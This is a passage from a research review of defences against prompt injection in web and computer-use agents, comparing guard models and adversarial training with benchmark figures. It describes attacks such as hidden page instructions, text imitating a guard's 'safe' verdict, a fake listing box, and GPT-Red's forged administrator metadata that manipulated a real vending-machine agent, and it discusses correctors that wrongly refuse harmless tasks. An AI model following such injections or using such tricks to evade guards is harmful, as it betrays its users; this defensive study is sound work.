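In the two failures that Chen and colleagues examined, the guard detected the planted instruction but failed to account for it as its reasoning continued, and classified the page as safe. These errors had little to do with the page itself, so more realistic training pages wouldn't necessarily prevent them.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

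Real websites contain many of the features that attackers use, such as HTML comments, hidden form fields for security codes, and invisible text for screen readers. If only the injected pages in a training set have these features, a guard can learn the wrong rule, as an agent can with pop-ups.

*BrowseSafe* adds harmless examples, called distractors, to its training pages. The researchers studied 100,000 anonymised outputs from a browser agent with millions of users to learn what it sees in practice. They took text from real sites, wrapped it in one of eight styles of HTML template and added distractors to both injected and clean pages. They either hid the attack in the page's code or had a language model rewrite a visible paragraph, list item or table cell to include it. The dataset has 14,719 pages, with 11,039 for training and the rest for testing.

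The pages take their wording from real sites and their structure from templates, so the guard doesn't train on the original HTML of any website.

The builders ran more than 20 detection models on these pages and averaged their balanced accuracy, which is the mean of recall and the share of clean pages that a model correctly passes. The average fell from 90.2% without distractors to 81.2% with three, then stayed between 79.4% and 82.9% as more were added. The builders conclude that many models mistake a complicated page for a malicious one. That mistake would lower balanced accuracy, but so would missed attacks, and the averages don't show how much each kind of error contributed.

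The wording of the attack mattered about as much. Average balanced accuracy was 84.9% for direct commands, 77.1% for instructions presented as standard procedure, and 74.6% for text that avoids all the usual warning signs. The models also did better on attacks in hidden code than on attacks rewritten into visible text. An injected training page with an obvious command in an HTML comment is therefore easy to detect for two reasons, whether or not the rest of the page is realistic.

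The BrowseSafe guard, a fine-tuned version of an open Qwen3 model, had a recall of 84.1% and a precision of 97.8%, giving an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 0.904. The highest-scoring general model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.863. It refused to classify several hundred of the pages, and the guard's builders counted those refusals as flags. The comparison models date from 2025, so the guard's lead may not hold against current models.

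The builders say that guards trained without distractors memorised words that are common in attacks. They give no figures for this, but it is a plausible warning for anyone who trains on very clean synthetic pages.

WARD uses paired training examples. For a given page and injection channel, Gemini 3 Flash writes one malicious text and one harmless one, so the guard can't do well by flagging every pop-up. Slightly more than half of the 177,585 samples are harmless.

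### Real pages or familiar channels?

WARD is the only one of the three projects with separate published results for training on real and synthetic pages. Cao and colleagues began with 808 popular sites, created five harmless tasks for each, and sent an agent through the tasks for up to 100 steps, saving the HTML and a screenshot at every step. They also built 20 platforms, which included collaborative tools, email, messaging, shops and social media. They used 709 of the sites and 10 of the platforms for the main training, and kept the rest for later training and testing.

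The two sources use different injection channels. On the captured pages, the attack appears in an added interface element: a pop-up, banner, alert, badge, notification, chat window or footer. On the built platforms, it appears in something a user might write, such as an email, message, post, comment or product description. This is a sensible way to vary the training data, but changing the page source also changes the channel.

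The next table shows recall for guards trained on each source. The figures before training come from the same paper's tests of the unmodified models, Qwen-3.5-0.8B and Qwen-3.5-2B.

| Model and training pages | WARD-Test (captured and built) | Popup (captured) | EIA (captured) | VPI-Bench (cloned) | WASP (cloned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, before training | 73.67% | 74.31% | 78.71% | 67.65% | 85.71% |
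| 0.8B, built platforms only | 95.33% | 81.17% | 87.84% | 99.35% | 100% |
| 0.8B, captured pages only | 86.40% | 100% | 100% | 76.47% | 100% |
| 0.8B, both | 98.80% | 99.74% | 100% | 98.69% | 100% |
| 2B, before training | 85.20% | 84.65% | 83.38% | 64.38% | 95.24% |
| 2B, built platforms only | 96.80% | 88.23% | 90.77% | 100% | 100% |
| 2B, captured pages only | 87.93% | 100% | 100% | 80.39% | 85.71% |
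| 2B, both | 99.27% | 99.96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Neither real nor synthetic pages were enough on their own. The 0.8B guard trained only on captured real pages missed 72 of the 306 attacks in VPI-Bench, while the one trained on ten built platforms missed two. For the 2B model, training only on captured pages reduced recall on WASP from 80 of 84 attacks to 72. The guards trained on the synthetic pages of built platforms missed many of the attacks in Popup and EIA.

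One possible explanation is that covering the injection channel in a guard's training matters more than using real pages. The Popup result fits this well, since the captured training pages included pop-ups and the built platforms didn't, and only the guards trained on captured pages detected every hostile pop-up.

The VPI-Bench results may also fit. Pop-ups make up 77.5% of the benchmark's attacks, and the 0.8B guard trained on captured pages caught 76.5% of them all. A guard that caught almost every pop-up and missed almost every email and message would score about the same. But the paper doesn't give this guard's recall for each channel, so the match could be a coincidence.

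The guard trained on built platforms clearly didn't need a familiar channel to detect pop-up attacks. Its training included no pop-ups, yet it missed only two attacks in VPI-Bench, so it must have caught at least 235 of the 237 pop-ups. The content of the instructions may have mattered more. Many pop-ups in VPI-Bench contain instructions to upload or delete private files or to run commands, which look suspicious anywhere on a page. The pop-ups in the 2024 attack mainly contained instructions to click.

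The EIA results are also hard to interpret. EIA places its attacks in a form field, which neither kind of training page included. The guards trained on captured pages still found all the attacks, and the others found 88% to 91%. Training on real pages may have helped, or EIA's text may resemble the interface notices on WARD's captured pages more than it resembles an email or a comment.

Guards may instead do best on the kind of page they trained on, which would explain the Popup, EIA and VPI-Bench results equally well. Guards trained on captured pages did better on Popup and EIA, which use captured pages, and guards trained on imitations did better on VPI-Bench, which uses imitations. WASP is a partial exception because the 0.8B guard trained on captured pages found all 84 attacks, even though they appeared on cloned sites and in an unfamiliar channel.

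The results therefore show that real pages aren't always better training material than synthetic ones, but they don't establish that the channel is the reason. Several other differences could have contributed:

- The attack wording differs between the sources. Text for a banner sounds like a notice from the site, while text for an email sounds like a person.
- The amount and variety of data differ. The captured pages come from 3,545 tasks on 709 sites, and the built pages from 200 tasks on 10 platforms. Cao and colleagues don't describe a run with equal numbers of samples.
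- The location differs between test sets. Popup's attacks appear only in the screenshot and EIA's only in the HTML, so a guard that relied more on one of them would do better on one test.

The comparison also reports only recall, and a guard that flagged every page would score 100% on all five tests. The unmodified 0.8B model wrongly flagged about 22% of the clean pages in Popup, and the finished WARD guard of the same size wrongly flagged about 0.04%. There is no false-positive rate for the guards trained on one source, so some of their perfect scores could have come with many false alarms.

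*BrowseSafe* provides separate evidence that new channels are difficult. It reports results for new versions of the guard, each trained without one kind of variation and then tested on it.

| What was new in the test | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.905 |
| Websites | 0.935 |
| Types of attack | 0.863 |
| Placements in the page | 0.788 |

New websites caused no loss, while new placements caused the largest loss. This supports the view that trainers should vary where they put injections before they collect more sites. However, the text from the new websites was put into the same eight template styles as the training pages, so the test shows that the guard could handle new content but not the HTML of an unseen site. The placements also differ in wording, because a language model rewrites the visible ones to suit the page.

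A guard can also miss an attack because it doesn't read the type of input that contains it. In the WARD team's tests, BrowseSafe detected 94.77% of EIA's attacks but none of Popup's. BrowseSafe reads HTML, and Popup's attacks appear only in the screenshot, so better training pages could not have helped.

To separate the effect of page source from that of attack channel, an experiment would need four training sets of equal size: pop-ups on captured pages, pop-ups on built platforms, emails on captured webmail pages, and emails on built ones. It would have to use the same attack texts for both page sources and report each guard's false positive rate as well as its recall. WARD's tools could probably produce most of this data, since they already insert text into both kinds of page.

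### False alarms during ordinary browsing

Cao and colleagues also ran the guards alongside agents doing ordinary WebArena tasks. They assumed all the pages were harmless, so they counted any flag as a false alarm. The table gives the share of steps each guard flagged, with three models operating the browser. The last column shows how much each guard reduced the share of tasks the GPT-4o agent completed.

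| Guard | GPT-4o agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent | Gemini 3 Flash agent | Completion lost, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard-4B | 7.17% | 5.27% | 5.05% | 5.91 points |
| WebAgentGuard-8B | 13.12% | 11.55% | 13.62% | 7.88 points |
| WARD-0.8B | 0.26% | 0.20% | 0.35% | 0.37 points |
| WARD-2B | 0.25% | 0.22% | 0.24% | 0.25 points |

With the GPT-4o agent, WebAgentGuard-8B flagged about 1,000 of 7,605 steps, and WARD-2B flagged about 19. If these false alarms were independent, WebAgentGuard-8B would have about a 94% chance of interrupting a 20-page task at least once, and WARD-2B would have about a 5% chance. The measured loss of completed tasks is much smaller than 94%, partly because the tasks were shorter and partly because some interrupted tasks would have failed anyway.

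WebAgentGuard-8B raised false alarms on 19.55% of steps on the forum and 18.46% on GitLab, but only 4.62% on Wikipedia and 6.20% on the map site. People on forums and code-hosting sites often tell each other what to do. WebAgentGuard was trained on pages where any unrelated instruction counted as an attack, which may have prepared it badly for this kind of text.

The comparison can't show whether WARD's real pages caused the improvement, because WARD's training set is also 33 times larger, its base models are newer, and it includes harmless texts in the same channels as attacks. The comparison also comes from the WARD paper itself, although the overlap between the two teams makes it less likely that they set up the older guard badly. WebArena's sites are clones, so the closest match in WARD's training data may well be the platforms built for it rather than the real pages.

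False alarms are also easier to avoid on WebArena than on live sites because WebArena lacks clutter and pop-ups. WARD was trained with harmless pop-ups and made almost no false alarms on the clean pages in Popup, which is encouraging. But a false-alarm rate of 0.25% on cloned sites can't be used to estimate the rate over a week of browsing on the live web.

Chen and colleagues propose asking the user when the guard flags a page. If the user confirms that the page is harmless, the agent continues. In their WebArena tests on the shop and the map, one confirmation recovered part of the lost performance. This makes false alarms less disruptive, but the method depends on users noticing when a warning is real, and they may stop reading warnings if most are false.

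### Attackers that adapt

One stage of WARD's training simulates an attacker who keeps trying. Gemini 3 Flash writes an injection for a saved page, using the guard's earlier verdicts and reasoning to improve each attempt. The same model, in a separate role, rejects injections that seem too weak to divert an agent. Cao and colleagues then train the guard on the injections it missed, and repeat the process over three rounds.

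They tested the guards on sites not used in this training, with up to ten attempts per sample instead of the five used in training. Before the adaptive stage, at least one attempt succeeded against the 0.8B guard for 28.75% of samples and against the 2B guard for 21.88%. Afterwards, the rates fell to 5.62% and 3.12%.

Before that stage, the same guards had a recall of more than 99% on all five fixed test sets. Those scores were therefore a poor guide to how they would do against a persistent attacker. A similar weakness could remain after adaptive training, because the test used the same attacker model and procedure as the training. The test was also fairly small. The percentages would fit 160 samples, with nine getting past the 0.8B guard and five getting past the 2B guard. Ten attempts is also a modest number compared with the adaptive test of seven agents described earlier, which allowed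 up to 64.

An attack in this test succeeds if the guard misses a text that Gemini 3 Flash rates as strong enough. No agent reads the page and acts on it, so the rates are not comparable with attack success rates for agents. In a separate test with real agents on VPI-Bench, WARD reduced the attack success rate to zero, compared with an average of 77% for an unprotected Gemini-based browser agent. That test used fixed attacks and cloned sites.

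Cao and colleagues ran one adaptive test with a different attacker. PIArena, a system for testing prompt injection, used GPT-5.1 to rewrite attacks over several rounds. The attacks succeeded on average 3.23% of the time against WARD-0.8B and 3.08% against WARD-2B, compared with averages of 46% to 92% against three other defences. This is better evidence that WARD hasn't just learned to recognise one attacker's patterns. But PIArena's tasks involve answering questions, summarising documents and completing code, and none use web pages. The results also don't include a false positive rate, so we can't tell how many harmless documents WARD would have blocked.

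Attackers can target the guard as well as the agent, for example by adding text that imitates the guard's verdict and declares the page safe. Chen and colleagues tried a direct command of this kind on WebAgentGuard and found that recall usually improved, probably because the command looked suspicious. Cao and colleagues instead copied the format of each guard's answers. When they put this text in the HTML of their own test pages, WebAgentGuard-8B's recall fell from 85.20% to 22.93%. WARD, which had extra training on 10,500 malicious samples with similar attacks, had a recall of 100% in every version of the test. The test wording was new to WARD, but Cao and colleagues tried only one wording for each guard, so other forms might still work.

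WARD's remaining failures show why live pages could be difficult. In one case, the user asked for ten used bicycles in Berlin under 200 euros, with their prices and neighbourhoods. The attacker added a "Smart Search" box to the marketplace page with ten invented listings in exactly that format. WARD classified the page as harmless. The box contained no obvious command, and real shops often show similar recommendations. Cao and colleagues point out that a guard strict enough to catch it would probably raise more false alarms on ordinary pages.

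## Experiments on agents trained against injections in simulation

Unlike a guard model, an agent needs a training environment that responds to its actions, and four projects have each built a simulated one. Three of them also train an attacker, as Cao and colleagues did for the WARD guard. None has published separate results for a trained defender facing injections on live websites.

### Three models in an imagined web

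AdvSim2Real trains its agent on pages that a web world model writes. Hashmi and colleagues start with three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and train each for a different job:

- The task writer makes up a request and a starting page.
- The adversary writes an injection and chooses when it should appear.
- The agent carries out the request.

Two other models stay fixed throughout. The world model, WebWorld-14B, writes the page that follows each action. Qwen3.8-27B reads the whole run and judges whether the agent completed the request.

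Training has a skill stage and an attack stage, with three rounds in each. The skill stage contains no injections. The task writer proposes tasks, the agent tries each one several times, and the task writer earns the most for tasks that the agent completes half the time:

task reward = 1 − 2 × |success rate − 0.5|

The task writer earns a reward of 1 for a task that the agent completes in three of six runs, about 0.33 for a task that it completes once, and 0 for a task that it always completes. The task writer also loses some of its reward for near-copies. The agent would learn nothing from tasks that it always or never completes, but these remained common even with this reward. In one recorded round, all the attempts in 178 of 300 groups had the same result.

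The attack stage works like this:

1. The task writer, which no longer changes, proposes new tasks. The agent tries them without an attack, and the software keeps those that it completes at least half the time.
2. The agent runs these tasks several more times, and the software saves the runs.
3. The adversary sees the request and the starting page, then proposes an injection and a step at which to insert it.
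4. The software replays each successful run up to that step and asks the world model to include the injection in the next page. The agent continues from there.
5. The adversary earns a reward for each run that changes from success to failure, provided that most of a phrase it chose in advance appears on the page.
6. The agent trains on a mixture of new attacks, attacks from earlier rounds and tasks with no attack.

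Suppose the agent succeeds in four of six runs without an attack. After the injection, three of those four fail, but the injected text appeared in only two of the three. The adversary's reward is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, minus any deduction for repetition. The two runs that failed without an attack don't count, so the adversary isn't rewarded when a task is too hard for the agent.

The test set has 150 form-filling tasks, of which 50 are close variants of eight others. In some tasks, the agent must find the cheapest item that meets several conditions, and in others it must calculate an invoice. Each form has two fields that the agent must leave alone and two buttons, "Save draft" and "Reset all", that it must never press. In one example, an injected notice told the agent to press "Reset all". The untrained agent did so immediately. The trained agent took five actions with the notice in view and never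 pressed the button.

### Most of the gain came before any attack

The table shows task completion without an attack and under attack, with the results under attack averaged over three versions of the adversary saved during training. Each agent did all 150 tasks three times. The last two rows show an agent that skipped the skill stage and a larger model with no AdvSim2Real training.

| Agent | No attack | Under attack | Difference |
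|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.89% | 48.07% | 26.82 points |
| After the skill stage | 79.33% | 54.34% | 24.99 points |
| After both stages | 81.33% | 57.48% | 23.85 points |
| Attack stage only | 76.67% | 57.04% | 19.63 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 78.22% | 56.96% | 21.26 points |

Task completion under attack rose by 9.41 points in total. Two thirds of that gain, 6.27 points, came from the skill stage, before the agent had seen an injection. The agent had become better at filling in forms, which also helped when an adversary interfered. An untrained model about twice the size did almost as well under attack as the fully trained agent, which also suggests that general skill accounts for much of the result.

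The attack stage raised task completion under attack by 3.14 points, which is about the same as the standard deviation between runs of the skill-stage agent (2.93 points). The gain was 5.78 points against the earliest adversary, 2.54 against the next version and 1.11 against the latest. All three adversaries had supplied attacks for the agent's training, so these figures don't measure resistance to unfamiliar adversaries.

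But training on injections does have an effect. The agent that skipped the skill stage gained only 1.78 points without an attack and 8.97 points under attack, so its improvement was mostly specific to attacks. It ended within half a point of the agent that went through both stages. The two kinds of training seem to overlap, so whichever comes first accounts for most of the gain in completion under attack. Hashmi and colleagues trained each version only once, so another training run could split the gain differently.

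They also compared runs of the same task with and without an attack, which removes some of the effect of general skill. On tasks the untrained agent completed without an attack, it failed 40% to 46% of the time under attack, depending on the adversary. The fully trained agent failed 31% to 39% of the time on the same measure. This is better evidence of resistance than the overall completion rate, but it doesn't separate the two stages.

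#### An adversary from outside the training

The researchers then replaced the adversary with Kimi-K3, a frontier model not used in the training. It could still inject only once per run. Completion under attack was 23.00% for the untrained agent and 30.72% for the fully trained one, a relative improvement of about a third.

Nobody tested the skill-stage agent against Kimi-K3, so the 7.72-point gain could have come from either stage. The agent had already reached 29.67% against Kimi-K3 after one round of the attack stage, and two more rounds added about a point. Against the familiar adversaries, the first round slightly reduced attacked completion, from 54.34% to 53.70%. Most of the gain against Kimi-K3 may therefore also have come from the skill stage.

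Part of the trained agent's advantage may also come from finishing on time. In the Kimi-K3 runs, the untrained agent used up its 12 actions without a final message 28.3% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the trained agent. An attacker with a single injection still reduced the trained agent's completion by about 51 points.

These figures measure only task completion, so an agent that presses a forbidden button and one that gets confused and stops both count as failures. The results therefore can't be compared with those from WASP.

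### What the browser test measured

For the transfer test, the researchers turned the starting pages of the same 150 tasks into HTML and opened them in Chromium, a real browser. A program checked the submitted form, so neither the world model nor the judge affected the score. The success rate under this strict check rose from 25.56% before training to 31.78%, 43.56% and 44.44% after the three rounds of the skill stage.

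The test shows that skill learned in the world model works in ordinary browser software. It doesn't show whether the skill works on live sites, because the pages are the benchmark's own forms, without advertisements, logins or other people's text. The test also included no attacks and used only agents from the skill stage, not those trained on injections, so the robustness gain from injection training was never measured in a browser.

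The simulator also gave a poor estimate of the skill gain. The skill stage added 4.44 points in the world model and 18.88 in the browser, which would be a transfer ratio of more than 4. The next table compares the results for matching tasks and runs.

| Where the agent succeeded | Before training | After the skill stage |
|---|---|---|
| World model and browser | 23.1% | 42.9% |
| World model only | 51.8% | 36.4% |
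| Browser only | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Neither | 22.7% | 19.1% |

Before training, more than two thirds of the successes in the world model were failures in the browser. The untrained agent already scored fairly well in simulation, which left little room for improvement there. The browser test showed progress that the simulated score did not, especially in finishing the form. The share of runs that ended without a submission fell from 16.2% to 2.0%.

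Even after the skill stage, the agent submitted a form with at least one wrong value in half of the browser runs. On tasks that required choosing the cheapest option that met every condition, no agent passed the strict check in any of its 60 runs, although the judge had accepted 40% to 58% of the corresponding runs in the world model.

### How simulator errors affect the robustness figures

Some attacked runs contained no injection because the adversary could wait for a better moment. The three trained versions requested an injection in only 67% to 81% of runs. In runs with a request, completion was 41.75% before training, 46.50% after the skill stage and 49.45% after both stages. These scores rank in the same order as in the main results, but each is about six to eight points lower.

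The world model could also soften or drop implausible requests. Each request included a phrase meant to appear on the page, but for the trained adversaries the phrase appeared word for word in fewer than 0.5% of runs. A reworded notice may still have reached the agent, since completion was much lower in runs with a request. For Kimi-K3, the world model displayed the phrase in 72% to 81% of runs. Kimi-K3's greater success may therefore come partly from getting its text onto the page, as well as from writing more persuasive injections.

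A missing injection makes the agent look more robust than it is, but the world model can also make an attack more effective than it would be on a real site. In 29.1% of matched pairs, the agent succeeded without an attack and failed with one. In about one in seven of these pairs, it took the same actions both times and only its final message differed. In one such case, the world model responded to the "submit" click with a notice that the submission had been blocked, because an injected warning had appeared earlier. The world model had in effect followed the injection itself, whereas a real site wouldn't stop accepting forms because of a user's comment.

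The world model may also remove a button that the task requires, in which case the agent fails whatever it does. Nobody checked whether tasks could still be completed after an injection.

Invented values cause the opposite error. If the agent leaves the postcode blank and presses "submit", the world model may write a confirmation page with the correct postcode, and the judge may accept it. The judge also makes its own mistakes, such as approving two training runs that submitted totals of 10,102 and 8,862 when the right answer was 21,042. Errors like these inflate completion rates both with and without an attack.

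Subtracting the score before training from the score after it doesn't reliably cancel these errors. The agent learned from the same simulator and judge that later scored it, so it could have learned behaviour that only they reward. The adversary could have learned to make the world model block submissions, which wouldn't work on real sites. The browser test partly guards against this problem in the skill stage, but the attack stage has no such check.

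After the skill stage, 54% of the agent's successes in the world model were also successes in the browser. If the same proportion applied under attack, the fully trained agent's 57.48% would fall to roughly 31% in the browser. The real figure could be higher or lower, because nobody knows how the injections would affect the agent in a browser.

### From templated pages to cloned sites

In *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether injection resistance carries over from one kind of page to another. They used their system, DMAST, to train an agent on MiniWoB++'s templated pages, then attacked the agent on 28 new MiniWoB++ tasks and on 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, which uses cloned sites.

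The attacker tries to make the agent reveal invented private data, such as a password, that the researchers put in the agent's instructions. At every step, the attacker can add HTML to the page, for example to create a false error message with a form. The browser produces the screenshot and the accessibility tree (a text outline of the page) from the altered page, so the same deception appears in both. In a preliminary test on a 27-billion-parameter model, attacks caused leaks in 24.1% of runs when they appeared only in the accessibility tree, 34.4% when they appeared only in the screenshot, and 35.7% when they appeared in both.

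The agent is a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B. It learns in three stages:

1. It imitates successful runs by the 27-billion-parameter model, some with attacks and some without.
2. It trains on attacked pages paired with the action that was correct before the attack. Another model, which can see both versions of the page, writes reasoning that stays on the task and never mentions the attack.
3. It plays against an attacker that shares its weights, so that both roles improve together. The agent earns +1 only if it completes the task without a leak, and −1 otherwise, so refusing to act doesn't pay.

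Every agent in the main tests faced the same fixed 27-billion-parameter attacker. The table shows how often each agent leaked the data and how often it completed the task safely.

| Agent | MiniWoB++ leaks | MiniWoB++ completion | VisualWebArena leaks | VisualWebArena completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.9% | 14.0% | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| After imitation | 16.8% | 19.5% | 36.4% | 5.1% |
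| After task-focused reasoning | 15.3% | 23.3% | 36.7% | 8.2% |
| After self-play | 10.8% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 10.2% |
| Warning in the prompt, no training | 7.4% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| Full training and warning | 4.5% | 25.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% |

Leaks fell by 8.1 points on the templated pages and 19.8 on the cloned sites, a transfer ratio of about 2.4. The proportional reductions are much closer, at 43% and 48%, because the agent initially leaked more on the cloned sites. The VisualWebArena sample is small, and the margin of error on the 19.8-point drop, based on the standard errors, is roughly ±13 points. The result is still clear evidence that resistance learned on very simple pages can help on more realistic ones.

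In DMAST, self-play accounted for 15.3 of the 19.8 points of improvement on the cloned sites. In AdvSim2Real, by contrast, most of the gain under attack came from ordinary practice. The difference in measures probably matters, because DMAST counts leaks, which an agent can avoid without getting better at its task, while AdvSim2Real counts completed tasks.

On the cloned sites, training cut leaks by 19.8 points but raised safe completion by only 4.0 points, or about four more tasks. So in most of the runs where training prevented a leak, the agent must have failed in some other way. The main comparison doesn't include a completion rate without attacks, so it can't show how many of these failures the attack caused and how many came from a weak agent.

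A simple warning prevented more leaks than the training did, although it halved the completion rate on VisualWebArena. Adding the warning to the trained agent gave the lowest leak rate on both kinds of page. Each agent completed only three to ten tasks on VisualWebArena, too few for the completion rates to show which version was the most useful.

DMAST's attacker can also put a working form anywhere on any page, which someone posting a comment on a real site can't do. But the attacker always has the same goal, so the results don't show how the agent would resist an attempt to alter an order or delete a file.

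### From text simulation to graphical interfaces

*MirrorGuard* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate model to correct the agent's reasoning. This model reads the agent's plan before each action. If the agent is about to delete a file, for example, the model might rewrite the plan so that the agent checks the file's contents first. The agent then chooses an action based on the new plan, and the task can continue.

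All the safety training takes place in text. A simulator keeps a structured record of the open windows, files and interface elements on an imaginary computer. A language model updates the record after each action, and ordinary code turns it into a description for the agent. A file stays in the record until something deletes it, which avoids some of the inconsistencies that arise when a model writes each page freely. The language model can still get an update wrong, but later descriptions will be consistent with the error.

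The training set has 24,383 examples. In 14,849 of them, the agent's plan was unsafe and another model wrote a correction. The rest contain safe plans, which teach the corrector not to correct every plan. The corrector is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that had already learned to connect images and text. Zhang and colleagues expected this to let the corrector apply rules it learned from text when it was given screenshots.

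The tests of MirrorGuard used six agents in graphical interfaces and two collections of risky computer tasks, OS-Harm and RiOSWorld. The table shows the share of tasks in which each of four agents behaved unsafely. The untrained corrector received the same instructions as MirrorGuard and has about ten times as many parameters.

| Agent | OS-Harm, no defence | OS-Harm, MirrorGuard | RiOSWorld, no defence | RiOSWorld, untrained corrector | RiOSWorld, MirrorGuard |
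|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 34.5% | 2.7% | 62.9% | 49.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.9% | 2.9% | 59.3% | 57.5% | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.5% | 0.0% | 47.2% | 52.8% | 14.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 30.0% | 1.8% | 66.5% | 48.4% | 13.0% |

The comparison with the untrained corrector shows that correcting plans wasn't enough without training. Training in simulation made a large difference, even though it included no screenshots. These agents date from 2025 or earlier, so their starting rates may not apply to current agents.

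However, the unsafe rate counts more than successful injection attacks. Both collections also include harmful requests from the user, and OS-Harm includes damaging mistakes by the agent. A corrector that refuses to help write malware lowers the unsafe rate without resisting any injection. The overall figures therefore can't show how much of the improvement applies to prompt injection.

The test also left out two of RiOSWorld's 13 categories, phishing sites and phishing emails, both of which are important for web agents. The phishing sites were local copies of legitimate sites that differed only in their address, and agents often started on those pages, so Zhang and colleagues considered it unfair to penalise them for continuing. The phishing emails required a live Gmail account, which the researchers couldn't reliably restore after an agent deleted something. The same need to reset the environment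 leads trainers to use simulations.

On 39 harmless desktop tasks, MirrorGuard wrongly refused an average of 5.1%, or two tasks per agent. Think Twice, another corrector, wrongly refused 62.4%. Both had learned from text, but Think Twice had learned from structured tool calls instead of descriptions of screens, and Zhang and colleagues blame this mismatch. They also gave Think Twice captions instead of screenshots, so lost detail could have contributed. A corrected plan could also lead an agent away from its task without stopping it, and the refusal rate may not count such failures.

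### GPT-Red: the attacker and the defender

OpenAI's GPT-Red is a model trained to find prompt injections. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained it at about the scale of the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, a far larger scale than the other three projects could manage. They then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar use of reinforcement learning to find attacks on the company's browser.

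The team built the training environments from tasks already used to teach ordinary skills, and gave the attacker, GPT-Red, one place to interfere. In a browsing task, GPT-Red can rewrite the text of one website before the defender reads it. In a task based on screenshots, it can change a marked region such as a banner or comment. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. GPT-Red can try an attack on the defender, read the response and revise the text before submitting a final version. It earns a reward if that version succeeds, while the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its task.

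The attacker, GPT-Red, trains against many defenders at once. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often used a narrow range of attacks. With several, it had to look for weaknesses in each, and attacks written for one defender often failed on another.

#### Transfer of the attacker

GPT-Red's skill carries over to new simulated settings. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account, reports a test on a copy of a public competition whose scenarios were not part of the training. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants.

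The other test involved a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs built the agent that runs the machine. The agent talks to customers on Slack, changes prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation that closely matched it. It could use the simulation to send messages, see which tools the simulated agent used, and revise its attack. GPT-Red had three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, have the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

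GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three. Its attack included false metadata that made a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities, and tests of new safeguards were under way when it published the results.

This is direct evidence that attacks developed in simulation can work on a deployed system. The test involved one machine and a close simulation, and there is no success rate for the real system. The agent also takes its messages from a chat, so the test provides little evidence about websites, which are cluttered and change their layout. Still, it shows that a faithful copy of a system is useful to attackers as well as defenders. An attacker can practise on the copy without alerting anyone and needs only one of the resulting attacks to work on the original.

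#### Transfer of the defender

The vending-machine test didn't measure whether training on GPT-Red's attacks protects a deployed agent. Neither account names the model that ran the machine, and neither includes a repeat of the test with GPT-5.6. The evidence for the defender comes from other tests, all in simulated or recorded settings:

- **Stronger attacks.** GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, and the researchers tested it on the stronger half.
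- **New environments.** They kept one dataset from each area, such as web search, out of the training, along with the whole area of agentic coding. Across these tests and the one with stronger attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.
- **An active attacker.** GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the copy of the public competition and succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. The chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds would be higher.
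- **Attacks by people.** GPT-5.6 resisted every recorded attack from the competition, after the researchers corrected one scoring error.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. These injections arrive in a chat message that conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, so the figure doesn't measure resistance to hostile web pages.

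GPT-Red's contribution to GPT-5.6's resistance is hard to isolate because the comparisons are with older models, which differ in many other ways. Some of those models had also trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues and with GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI. A smaller experiment provides cleaner evidence that defenders trained against a learning attacker become more robust than those trained against a fixed one, but it also measured robustness to direct injections in chat.

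OpenAI says GPT-5.6's normal abilities were unaffected and that its resistance doesn't come from refusing legitimate requests. That makes incompetence an unlikely explanation for the low attack success rates. But the results include a test on a system outside the simulation only for the attacker, not for the defender.

### Where each study ran its tests

The table separates the pages used in training from those used in testing. It also lists GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 separately, because only GPT-Red, the attacker, was tested against a deployed system.

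| Study and system | Training | Simulated or templated tests | Cloned sites or sandboxed software | Live systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashmi and colleagues: AdvSim2Real agent | Pages from a world model | With and without attacks in the world model; skill-stage agents only, without attacks, in a browser | None | None |
| Liu and colleagues: DMAST agent | MiniWoB++ templated pages | Attacks on 28 new MiniWoB++ tasks | Attacks on 100 VisualWebArena tasks | None |
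| Zhang and colleagues: MirrorGuard corrector | Text simulation of a computer | No figures in the main comparison | Mixed safety risks in OS-Harm and RiOSWorld; false refusals in OSWorld | No separate results; live Gmail tasks excluded |
| Wallace and colleagues: GPT-Red, the attacker | Simulated tasks, including browsing, email and coding | New competition scenarios; simulated vending machine | Ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent | One vending machine, all three goals achieved |
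| Wallace and colleagues: GPT-5.6, the defender | Ordinary training plus GPT-Red's attacks | Stronger attacks, new datasets, a new task area and competition scenarios | No separate results | None reported |

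## Do models behave differently on pages they recognise as fake?

Training pages often share features that live sites don't have. Every address in The Zoo ends in ".zoo", CUA-Gym's applications have generic names and neutral colours, and Emelyanov and colleagues anonymised their mock sites with labels such as "bench_hotel_search". If an agent learns to resist injections only on pages with such features, it might not resist them on live sites.

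### How an agent could learn two standards

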